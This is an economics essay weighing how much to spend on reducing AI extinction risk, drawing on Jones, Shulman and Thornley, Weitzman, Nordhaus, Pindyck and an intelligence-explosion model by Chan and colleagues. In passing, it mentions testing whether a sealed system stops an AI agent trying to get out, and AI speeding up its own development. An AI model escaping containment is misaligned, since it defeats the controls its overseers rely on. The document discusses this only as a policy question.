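People should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Let W be what they would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, in years of GDP. Let e be the fraction of that risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, and T the number of years of spending. Jones shows that zero is best, approximately, when

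e × T × W < 1

In the baseline, half of a 1 percent risk is removable and a life is worth 120 years of consumption, so W is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. With e at 0.5 and T at 10, the product is 3. (Without the approximation it is about 4.2.)

The product approaches zero if any one factor is small enough. It falls to 0.6 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if a year's GDP eliminates only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half. It falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1 percent. So someone who thinks AI is almost certainly safe and someone who thinks catastrophe is unavoidable should both vote against the spending.

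A low value of life has the same effect. At the conference where Jones presented the paper, the economist Judy Chevalier used society's spending on asteroid defence to infer the value it places on a life. She got about $750,000, according to *i think we will be ok*, a blog post by Gans, an economist who attended. At that value the baseline product is about 0.2. But using her figure as the true value of a life assumes that society spends the right amount on asteroid defence, and Jones could reply that society neglects that risk too. US agencies get the $10 million figure from people's choices about dangerous jobs and safety equipment, which are better evidence because those people were deciding about their own lives.

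### Ten years of safety for one year's sacrifice

Jones's large spending figures fail the ordinary cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years comes to almost 1.6 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per American. This would lower each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The programme would therefore cost about four times what it is worth.

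Jones mixes units. He treats the ten years as one period and counts the safety that all ten years of spending would buy, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. In effect, he counts only one year of the spending's cost. The remaining life is worth about 120 single years of consumption, which is only about 12 ten-year blocks.

If both sides cover ten years, the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best spending is zero. This correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, because the formula uses only the product of the risk and the value of life. The figure of 15.8 percent of GDP is therefore right for a 10 percent risk, and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, mitigation is worth funding only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Many AI researchers put the risk higher. In a survey that Jones cites, the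 median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The same correction would make zero the best spending in far more than a third of his simulations. His rough estimate of 1.8 percent of GDP becomes about 0.2 percent, or around $55 billion, a year for a decade.

The correction does not change how much people should be willing to pay for complete safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different model and also finds that this amount is large. It calculates that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid doom, even if the probability of doom is about 1 percent, the bottom of the range among AI experts. But the paper assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain, so its figure is also an upper limit.

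A more useful question is how much a programme of a given size would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion a year, a third of a percent of GDP, "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that would cost about $3,000 per American. At $10 million a life, the spending would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year would have to cut the risk by about 0.09 points.

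Those targets look modest, but under Jones's baseline assumptions $100 billion a year would cut the risk by only about 0.01 points. He assumes that the first billion dollars does barely more good than the hundredth. If a few cheap precautions would achieve much of the reduction, the programme easily passes the cost-benefit test. The result depends on how much the first spending reduces the risk, and Jones had little evidence on that.

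He told Stanford's business school that he couldn't give an exact number, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). This claim is much weaker than the 15.8 percent figure and much more likely to be right. DT Next's *Future-proofing* repeats an estimate that worldwide spending on preventing an AI catastrophe was a little over $100 million in 2024.

### The Covid benchmark

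Jones also supports large spending by comparing AI with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If that sacrifice was reasonable, he suggests, a similar one might be reasonable to reduce the risk from AI, which many experts put at 0.3 percent or higher.

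At the same rate, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years. The annual figure is far below Jones's 15.8 percent but still more than $400 billion.

Jones gives the comparison limited weight. He concedes that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, so by that standard the 4 percent they gave up was too little.

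A further weakness is that the deaths happened despite the sacrifice. Giving up 4 percent of GDP reduced deaths from some higher number, which the benchmark omits, rather than removing a 0.3 percent risk. People also had private reasons to act in 2020. They could see hospitals filling up, and staying home protected them and their families. A taxpayer who pays for AI safety research gets no more protection than one who doesn't. So the pandemic is good evidence that people will accept large losses when a danger is visible and close, but weak evidence about how much they should spend on AI.

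### An ordinary test for a list of precautions

Shulman and Thornley assess a list of precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters with the same cost-benefit test that a US agency would apply to a road safety rule. This test does not require a model of the whole economy.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17 percent chance of at least one global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. If the danger is constant, the chance in any one decade is about 1.85 percent. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an American's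 chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley expect their whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, and so lower each American's chance of dying by at least 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range:

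181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

They then discount this sum at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if every cost came at the start and every benefit at the end. The present value is $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that figure, a value of life of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

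The units in this calculation match, and almost every step is cautious except the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. The paper defends that figure by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and claims that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The paper treats this as plausible, but it is a judgement that nobody can check.

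AI also accounts for very little of their budget, which allows up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. Most of the rest pays for defences against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. The pandemic measures have better support than the AI measures. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost. No past AI disaster provides a similar basis for estimating the benefits of spending on AI safety.

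By Shulman and Thornley's cautious method, spending $10 billion over a decade would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by about 1 in 65,000. A government could be very doubtful about AI safety research and still think the spending likely to achieve that reduction. Shulman and Thornley successfully defend spending $1 billion a year, but this is a tiny fraction of what Jones recommends, and their argument doesn't justify the larger sum.

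### Why governments need not adopt longtermism

Longtermists often argue for preventing catastrophes on the grounds that an enormous number of people might live in the future. If failing to bring those people into existence would be an overwhelming loss, even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction is worth almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is too demanding for a democracy to use. Voters would remove a government that followed it, because that government would raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists to avoid slightly risky research, and build self-sustaining underground colonies.

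Cost-benefit analysis rests largely on what citizens would pay for their own safety, so the spending it supports tends not to go much beyond what is in their interest. It is also familiar. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have ordered US agencies to use it for major regulations, and courts have struck down some rules because agencies neglected it.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this standard, because the most promising precautions pass the ordinary test anyway and the remaining ones would add less once those are in place. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that civilization never recovers if it does. The combined risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance reduce the combined risk to 0.5 percent. An early warning system that halves the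 second chance would have removed half a percentage point on its own, but after the laboratory reforms it removes only a quarter of a point.

The main exception is refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, which would save too few people alive today to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

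This reconciliation works well if cheap precautions remove most of the danger, but less well if the only effective precaution is a long delay in AI development. This is because a long delay puts the interests of living people in conflict with those of later generations, as in Bostrom's work on timing.

### Lashkari's objections

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper at the conference. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he calls the paper "admirably bold" but doubts several of its foundations.

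He points out that AI risk is more speculative than Covid. Doctors could count Covid deaths, and economists could estimate what the shutdowns cost. Climate change is also better understood than AI risk, with more predictable trends and more concrete disasters. Lashkari puts current US spending on climate mitigation and prevention at 0.6–1.2 percent, apparently of GDP. Jones's baseline would have the country spend more than ten times as much on a less understood danger.

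Uncertainty about the size of the risk does not by itself reduce what people should pay to remove it. If the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, removing it is worth as much on average as removing a known risk of 1 percent. Lashkari also raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means that people who don't know a probability plan for the worst value they find plausible. This would increase spending if they were unsure how large the risk is, but it could reduce spending to zero if they were unsure how well mitigation works, because the worst plausible case is that the money achieves nothing. Uncertainty about the effect of spending is therefore the more damaging part of the objection.

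Lashkari also asks about catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or a few people gaining control of the economy and the state. Economists cannot use the value of a statistical life to price those. Including them would strengthen the case for mitigation, though by an unknown amount.

His second major objection is that Jones treats how far to go with AI and how much to spend on making it safer as separate decisions, when they belong together. Most leading proposals for making AI safer would also affect how companies develop it. Gans goes further and writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically. If so, the cost of mitigation includes the growth and cures that people would have to wait for, which Jones leaves out.

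This objection is hard to dismiss for the largest budgets because of the size of the AI industry. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026, according to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). A mitigation budget of 15.8 percent of GDP would be almost nine times as large. There are not nearly enough researchers or computers to absorb that spending, so a large part of the money would have to pay for delay.

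The economist Justin Wolfers accepts that slowing down could mean losing America's bet on AI, and thinks the country should be more comfortable with that. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers 2026), he notes that the investment so far equals only a year or two of economic growth. That is a fair answer to people who worry about the money already spent, but the larger loss from a slowdown is whatever AI would have produced.

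Some safety work may not require a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among paying customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. If the extra computing power for safety comes out of the customers' share, stronger models arrive on the same dates. Gan's main scenario is an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received in that period, and the company does more of the safety work early, the chance falls to 51 percent. A starting chance of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. Allowing the company to slow its research on stronger models as well, with the same limit on lost services, lowers the chance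 by less than one additional percentage point.

Gan built these numbers from judgements about the risk, and they are not forecasts. They do show that mitigation and slowing down can be separate in principle. But in practice, safety research is hard to tell apart from other AI research and can itself make models more capable.

Lashkari's remaining objection is that Jones's model is static. In it, people choose once, knowing the risk. Real governments will learn about the danger while companies are using the technology and can then change course, so waiting has some option value. But some safety work is more valuable early. In Gan's model, knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger in every later month, so the company should do relatively more safety research at the beginning.

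AI may also become dangerous before it creates much wealth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back economic growth for some time. But an attacker may be able to do harm by disrupting just one essential system, for instance by hacking the financial system. If that is right, governments cannot count on AI to make them rich before they have to pay for protection from it.

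Lashkari's objections weaken the case for spending trillions of dollars much more than the case for spending a few billion. A small programme of safety research would sacrifice little of AI's benefit, and it can pass a cost-benefit test even if the research will probably fail. Governments can also stop funding it if they learn that the danger is small. Larger programmes need better evidence of what they would achieve, and their costs include any slowdown in AI development.

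### Inaction that free riding does not explain

Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, although the precautions would protect people in other countries too. If their figures are right, the United States would gain even if it paid the full cost alone. The government would then have no reason to wait for a treaty, so free riding cannot explain why it doesn't pay, and officials have either not done the analysis or not acted on it.

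Most climate policy, by contrast, is worth the cost only if countries agree to share the effort. Shulman and Thornley give the example of switching from fossil fuels to renewable energy. Some AI precautions may be similar. A $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would fail their cost-benefit test for the United States alone but could pass for a coalition.

US procedure makes it easy to neglect the cheaper precautions. The presidential orders on cost-benefit analysis apply to regulations that agencies propose, so an agency that proposes nothing on AI does not have to estimate how many people its inaction might kill. Politicians have little reason to ask for such an estimate, since few voters know much about the risks. For carbon emissions, by contrast, official estimates of the harm have existed for years, but carbon prices are still far below them.

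## The case for treating catastrophe as something to insure against

Jones, Shulman and Thornley all multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the value of the lives it would take. Martin Weitzman, an environmental economist at Harvard, thought nobody could do this calculation reliably for the worst climate outcomes. He wanted governments to cut emissions partly as insurance, much as people insure their houses against a disaster that will probably never happen.

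People sensibly pay more for insurance than they lose on average, because an extra dollar is worth more to them after a loss. Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance of losing half their consumption, and an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves (a curvature of 2, in Jones's terms). The average loss is 0.5 percent of consumption, but full insurance is worth almost 1 percent. If the possible loss is 90 percent of consumption, insurance is worth about 8 percent. If it is 99 percent, insurance is worth about half of the person's consumption, although the average loss is only about 1 percent. Rare disasters can therefore dominate the calculation, and the result depends on exactly how rare they are.

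### How ignorance fattens the tail

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, averaged 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He got about a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 7 °C and a 1 percent chance that it exceeds 10 °C. Warming could also release methane and carbon dioxide from thawing permafrost and other natural stores. With a rough allowance for that, he estimated that if governments tighten their policies only gradually, there is a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C of warming over about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

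His main argument doesn't depend on those numbers. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and scientists know its width (the standard deviation). An outcome five widths above the middle has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. But scientists must estimate the width from a limited record. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true width is twice their estimate, the chance of the same outcome rises to about 1 in 1,600.

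Averaging the curves of every width that fits the evidence gives a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls so slowly as outcomes get more extreme that the extremes can dominate the average. More data helps, but no finite amount makes the tail thin, because extreme events are too rare to provide much data.

Weitzman then asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Leaving discounting aside, the answer is the expected marginal utility of future consumption, which is the value of one more unit averaged over all possible outcomes. With a fat tail, that value can rise faster than the probability falls as outcomes get worse, making the average infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it would mean that people should give up nearly everything they have to make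 the future slightly safer.

### A sum that never settles

An example shows how an average can be infinite. Let c be future consumption as a share of today's, and let the value of an extra unit be c^−2. Suppose consumption falls to 2^−k, where k can be any positive whole number, so that consumption may fall to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on without end. An extra unit is then worth 4^k times as much as today.

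Now suppose that outcome k has a probability of 3·4^−k. The probabilities are 75 percent, 19 percent, 5 percent and so on, and they add up to 1. Each outcome contributes its probability times the value of an extra unit:

3·4^−k × 4^k = 3

The expected marginal utility is 3 + 3 + 3 + …, which grows without limit. In the twentieth outcome, people have about a millionth of today's consumption. That outcome has a probability of about 1 in 370 billion, yet it adds as much to the sum as the first.

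If the probability is 7·8^−k instead, it falls a little faster as the disasters get worse. Each outcome then contributes 7·2^−k, and the sum 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + … is 7. People should give up 7 units today to be sure of one more unit later, which is a lot but not absurd when consumption is certain to fall by at least half.

An analyst might try to rescue the first sum by ignoring everything worse than some cut-off:

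| Worst outcome counted | Sum with probability 3·4^−k | Sum with probability 7·8^−k |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 of today's consumption (k = 5) | 15 | 6.78 |
| 1/1,024 (k = 10) | 30 | 6.99 |
| 1/1,048,576 (k = 20) | 60 | 7.00 |

With the first set of probabilities, the answer is always three times the cut-off, so the analyst's choice of cut-off determines the answer. With the second set, the analyst can stop at 1/32 and be wrong by only about 3 percent.

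Weitzman's own model has a fatter tail than either of these, because the probability falls only as a power of k. Even if it fell as fast as 1/k^10, the contributions would grow from the seventh outcome onward.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman removed the infinity by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor, at which people die. He worked out the floor from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth λ times a year's consumption and the curvature is 2, the floor is

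1/(1 + λ)

With λ at 100, roughly the usual estimate for one person, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. But he was considering the end of civilization, or even of life on Earth, and thought that its value per person was presumably much higher. With λ at 1,000, the floor is 0.1 percent. In the first series above, lowering the floor this way moves the cut-off from about k = 7 to k = 10 and raises the answer from about 20 to 30.

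The amount people should pay to avoid a catastrophe also depends heavily on λ. With λ at 1,000, Weitzman calculates that people should be willing to give up about 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With λ at 100, the same formula gives 33 percent. Economists have no evidence on the value of civilization comparable to their evidence on the value of one life.

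### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's answer

Nordhaus (2009) argues in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty. One condition is that the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a strike is 1 in 10^20. Real societies, however, accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them is extremely expensive.

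The other condition is that the tail must be fat enough. Nordhaus thought evidence could rule this out for climate sensitivity. In the Vostok ice core from Antarctica, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together over the past 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the record overstates how much warming the gas causes. It therefore gives an upper limit, which he put at about 11 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. If an economist cuts the tail off at around 12 °C, the answer is no longer infinite.

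Nordhaus also looked at how often economies collapsed in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The chance that output per person would fall to a fraction c of its earlier level was roughly proportional to c raised to a power between 2.3 and 4.5, depending on the sample. He took 3 as a typical value and concluded that the theorem would hold only if the curvature were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

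That threshold should be 3. In the first series above, the chance of falling to c or below shrinks as c squared, and a curvature of 2 already makes the sum infinite. For the very worst collapses the power was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, so an ordinary curvature of 2.4 might be enough. The history of collapses is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus thought. It is also a weak guide to a planetary disaster, because most of these countries had an intact world economy around them.

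His best objection is that the theorem does not model the effect of any policy. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they would give people no reason to spend more on deflection, however terrible they are. A possible catastrophe justifies more spending only if the spending would make it less likely or less severe.

Weitzman had replied to the first version of this critique within months, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He grants that the infinity is easy to remove. An economist can cap the value of an extra dollar or cut off the tail, but the answer will still depend heavily on where the cap or cut-off is.

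The case for insurance also depends on the damage formula, which economists fit to small amounts of warming and then extend to large ones. A formula of the type DICE used at the time and one that Weitzman preferred can both give a 3.1 percent loss at 3 °C. At 10 °C, the first gives a loss of 26 percent and the second 30 percent, and at 20 °C they give 59 and 75 percent. Nobody can show which formula is right at these temperatures, because nobody has observed a world that warm.

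Nordhaus also hoped that people would see a disaster coming and change course. Weitzman called this closer to "an article of faith" than to a scientific argument. He estimated that about 70 percent of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after ten years, 35 percent after a century and 20 percent after a thousand years. He compared the dispute to one between two equally credible experts, where one tells a homeowner to buy full fire insurance and the other says it is unnecessary. The homeowner shouldn't decide by tossing a coin, because wrongly going without insurance costs far more than wrongly buying it.

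Nordhaus was right about the literal theorem. Weitzman himself, in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), calls it "an absurd result", since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one tonne of carbon dioxide. He keeps it as a warning that economists cannot leave out the tail just because they cannot measure it. He could not say how much the tail should raise the carbon price, because models that include catastrophes give answers that vary with their assumptions. His warning is a good reason to distrust precise figures like DICE's $50 a tonne, and to suspect they are too low.

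### High spending without a fat tail

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thought the argument over fat and thin tails was irrelevant. His 2010 paper, *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two probability distributions for warming by 2100. Both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5 °C, but the chance of more than 10 °C is 0.7 percent in the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1 percent in the fat-tailed one. He also assumes that warming of T °C cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, which means a 91 percent loss at 10 °C. This is far harsher than the damage assumed in DICE.

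With a curvature of 2, expected marginal utility is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. But Pindyck sees no reason why an extra dollar should ever be infinitely valuable, even to someone close to death. If its value stops rising once warming reaches 20 °C, expected marginal utility is 13 with the thin tail and 21 with the fat one. If it stops rising at 5 °C, the figures are 10.4 and 7.9, so the case for spending is stronger with the thin tail. This is because the thin-tailed distribution gives moderate warming a higher chance (22 percent for more than 3 °C, against 16 percent with the fat tail), and in his model even moderate warming does great damage.

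Pindyck concludes that expensive climate insurance can be justified without a fat tail, provided the chance of catastrophe is significant, though possibly small, and the precaution would avoid much of the loss. When people can do something about a threat that is nearly existential and "not totally improbable", they should act without waiting for economists to agree on the shape of the tail. He does not say that climate change meets this test. Nobody can tell whether the chance of more than 10 °C is below 1 percent or above 4 percent, and other possible catastrophes compete for the same money.

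### Extinction as a finite loss

Weitzman thought his theorem might apply to more than climate change. He listed other dangers whose worst outcomes might be as bad: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves), pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation. He did not feel that any of them was "nearly as critical as climate change", though he admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition".

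Weitzman gave reasons for only two of his comparisons between climate change and other dangers. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and he put a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries at about 10,000 times as likely as such a strike. He also thought that genetically modified crops were unlikely to overrun wild plants, because evolution has already produced countless combinations of genes. Neither reason applies to AI, since there is no record of superintelligent machines and evolution has not produced any. Weitzman worried most about the least understood dangers, and by that standard AI would rank high today.

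Daniel Raimi applies Weitzman's work to AI in *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2026 essay for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Raimi writes that AI is "like climate change on steroids". Both risks are global, possibly irreversible and possibly existential, but the worst climate harms are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts fear a catastrophe within several years. Raimi writes "I don't know" about how likely that is, but argues that even a small chance is reason enough to start building guardrails now.

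The conclusion is sensible, but the dismal theorem doesn't support it. The theorem is about losses that can keep growing while an extra dollar becomes ever more valuable to the people who suffer them. Extinction leaves nobody to value an extra dollar. People who pay to prevent it are buying a lower chance of dying, and they put a finite price on that.

At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion. By simple multiplication, removing a 1 percent chance of that loss is worth about $33 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance $3.3 billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance only $3.3 million. Other methods also give large but finite amounts. In one scenario of *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.

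The case for spending heavily on AI safety rests on a probability of extinction that is too high to ignore. Uncertainty about that probability doesn't produce a fat tail, because extinction either happens or it doesn't, and only the average of the plausible probabilities matters. But Weitzman's point about evidence still applies. A short record without disasters is not a strong enough reason to be sure that the chance is as low as one in a billion.

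AI disasters that people survive fit the theorem better. If a failure of power grids and banks left billions of people much poorer for years, an extra dollar would be worth far more to them than it is now, and nobody knows how bad such a failure could get. Economists would still know less about AI disasters than about climate change, where Weitzman at least knew to measure temperature. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for AI, analysts cannot even list the events whose probabilities they want to estimate.

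Carpenter and colleagues suggest estimating AI risks with a method from terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme asked large insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios, and underwriters working independently would estimate the probability and cost of each. This would help people think of dangers that have not happened yet, though an underwriter's probability for an unprecedented event would still be largely a guess.

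The comparison with insurance is also limited because insurance pays out after a loss, and no payout can compensate people for their extinction. AI precautions are more like fire sprinklers, which are worthwhile only if they prevent or limit the damage.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

In 1992, governments at the UN's Earth Summit adopted the Rio Declaration, which includes the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The declaration covers only the environment, but the same rule applied to AI would count against waiting for proof of harm before regulating.

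The precautionary principle covers only cost-effective measures, so governments still have to consider the price, and it doesn't tell them how much to spend. Weitzman describes the dismal theorem as a very strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle", but doesn't derive a budget from it. He offers a rough yardstick, which is that the United States already spent about 3 percent of national income on a clean environment. He also wanted more research on how fat the tail is and on emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from Earth. The equivalents for AI might be tests for dangerous abilities and reliable ways to shut systems down, which would cost much less than the trillions in Jones's model.

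Critics object that restraint can also end in catastrophe. A rule against anything that might end in catastrophe would therefore forbid both building AI and stopping it. Weitzman raised the problem himself, asking how to weigh the fat tail of climate change against the fat tails of remedies such as nuclear power, and whether people who took the principle too literally would "freeze all progress". A halt to AI might leave people without a treatment for the next pandemic, or let a less careful developer take the lead. A government enforcing a worldwide ban might need powers that it could later abuse.

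The usual reply is to compare the dangers on each side, and the result depends on the precaution. Keeping AI agents in a sealed system during tests takes developers time and money but is very unlikely to cause a disaster, whereas a worldwide ban enforced by threats of war could easily cause one. Supporters of a pause add that people can end a mistaken pause but cannot reverse extinction. This is a good argument for a short pause but a weaker one for a long pause, because the deaths of people waiting for a cure are also irreversible.

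The other common objection is that a tiny probability of a vast loss could justify anything. In a thought experiment that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a huge number of people. The victim doesn't believe the threat, but the stranger can always raise the number until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Nordhaus made a similar complaint about the theorem. He wrote that people who accepted it would probably "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" because there are so many unlikely disasters to consider. Weitzman quotes this remark and calls it rhetorical excess.

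Weitzman answered that only about half a dozen other dangers are serious and likely enough to matter, and that each deserves its own rough estimate. That is reasonable, but it relies on his judgement about which dangers belong on the list. A stronger reply is to put a finite value on the loss. The amount worth paying then shrinks with the probability, down to $3.3 million to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of killing every American. The objection still applies to longtermists who count an enormous number of future lives, because the loss they count can be large enough to outweigh almost any probability, however small.

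Supporters of AI precautions can also argue that the risk isn't tiny, since many AI researchers put it at 5 percent or more. But the probability that matters for a budget is the chance that a particular precaution prevents the catastrophe, which may be far smaller. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would break even if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of doing so.

A risk can justify precautions even if its probability is small. Governments routinely pay to remove risks of 1 in 100,000, and they can check the results by counting road deaths. In Pascal's mugging, the victim has no evidence at all for the mugger's threat. The evidence for AI precautions falls between these two cases. Nobody can count the extinctions they prevent, but developers can test whether a sealed system stops an AI agent that is trying to get out.

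## The case against comparing the two

The writers in the previous sections all put climate change and AI risk into the same kind of calculation and argue about the numbers. Other writers think the comparison itself is misleading. Some say it makes AI risk look better supported than it is, and others say it makes the risk look too mild.

### Measured harm and forecast harm

Climate change has a long record of actual damage. Prideaux cites losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and an estimate of 96,893 deaths in a single year from just one of the ways warming kills. By contrast, a popular claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade misreports a 2025 survey of 272 experts. They gave many kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome before 2030, but financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic.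 Climate change has already passed that threshold. Prideaux finds it galling that harm on this scale sounds apocalyptic when AI might cause it, yet is still debated when it comes from warming.

The complaint about a double standard is fair. But most of the harm in a climate cost-benefit analysis is also a forecast, though one that rests on tested physics and a much longer record than any forecast of an AI catastrophe does.

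Hattiangadi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the forecast of an AI catastrophe has no basis. They argue that a significant chance of doom requires AI companies to reach AGI soon. Nobody knows how to build AGI, so the companies must be counting on AI systems to work it out. But progress depends on better model designs, chips, data and training environments, and perhaps on discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made. A bottleneck in any of these could stop progress. They therefore call the chance of doom minuscule.

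Hattiangadi and colleagues mainly criticise *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and 20 others, including Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan, Winter and colleagues ask whether AI could soon speed up its own development so much that years of progress take months. They expect AI to do most of the work of AI research within a few years, and write only that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". Hattiangadi and colleagues wrongly report that they predict full automation by 2028. That date comes from a narrower extrapolation, that by 2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take a person several months.

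### When research speeds itself up

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI. To see whether the loop would speed up, they suppose that AI does all the research and that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to A, the quality of AI software. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before, and if λ is smaller, each takes more.

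Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. But if λ were 0.8, the next three doublings would take about 5.2, 6.0 and 7.0 months, and there would be no explosion.

The evidence doesn't settle which case is right. The central estimates of λ/β are between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three fields the 90 percent range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. Experiments might need more and more computing power, and a large training run can still take three months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that the most extreme kind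 of runaway growth is harder to achieve than economists' models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

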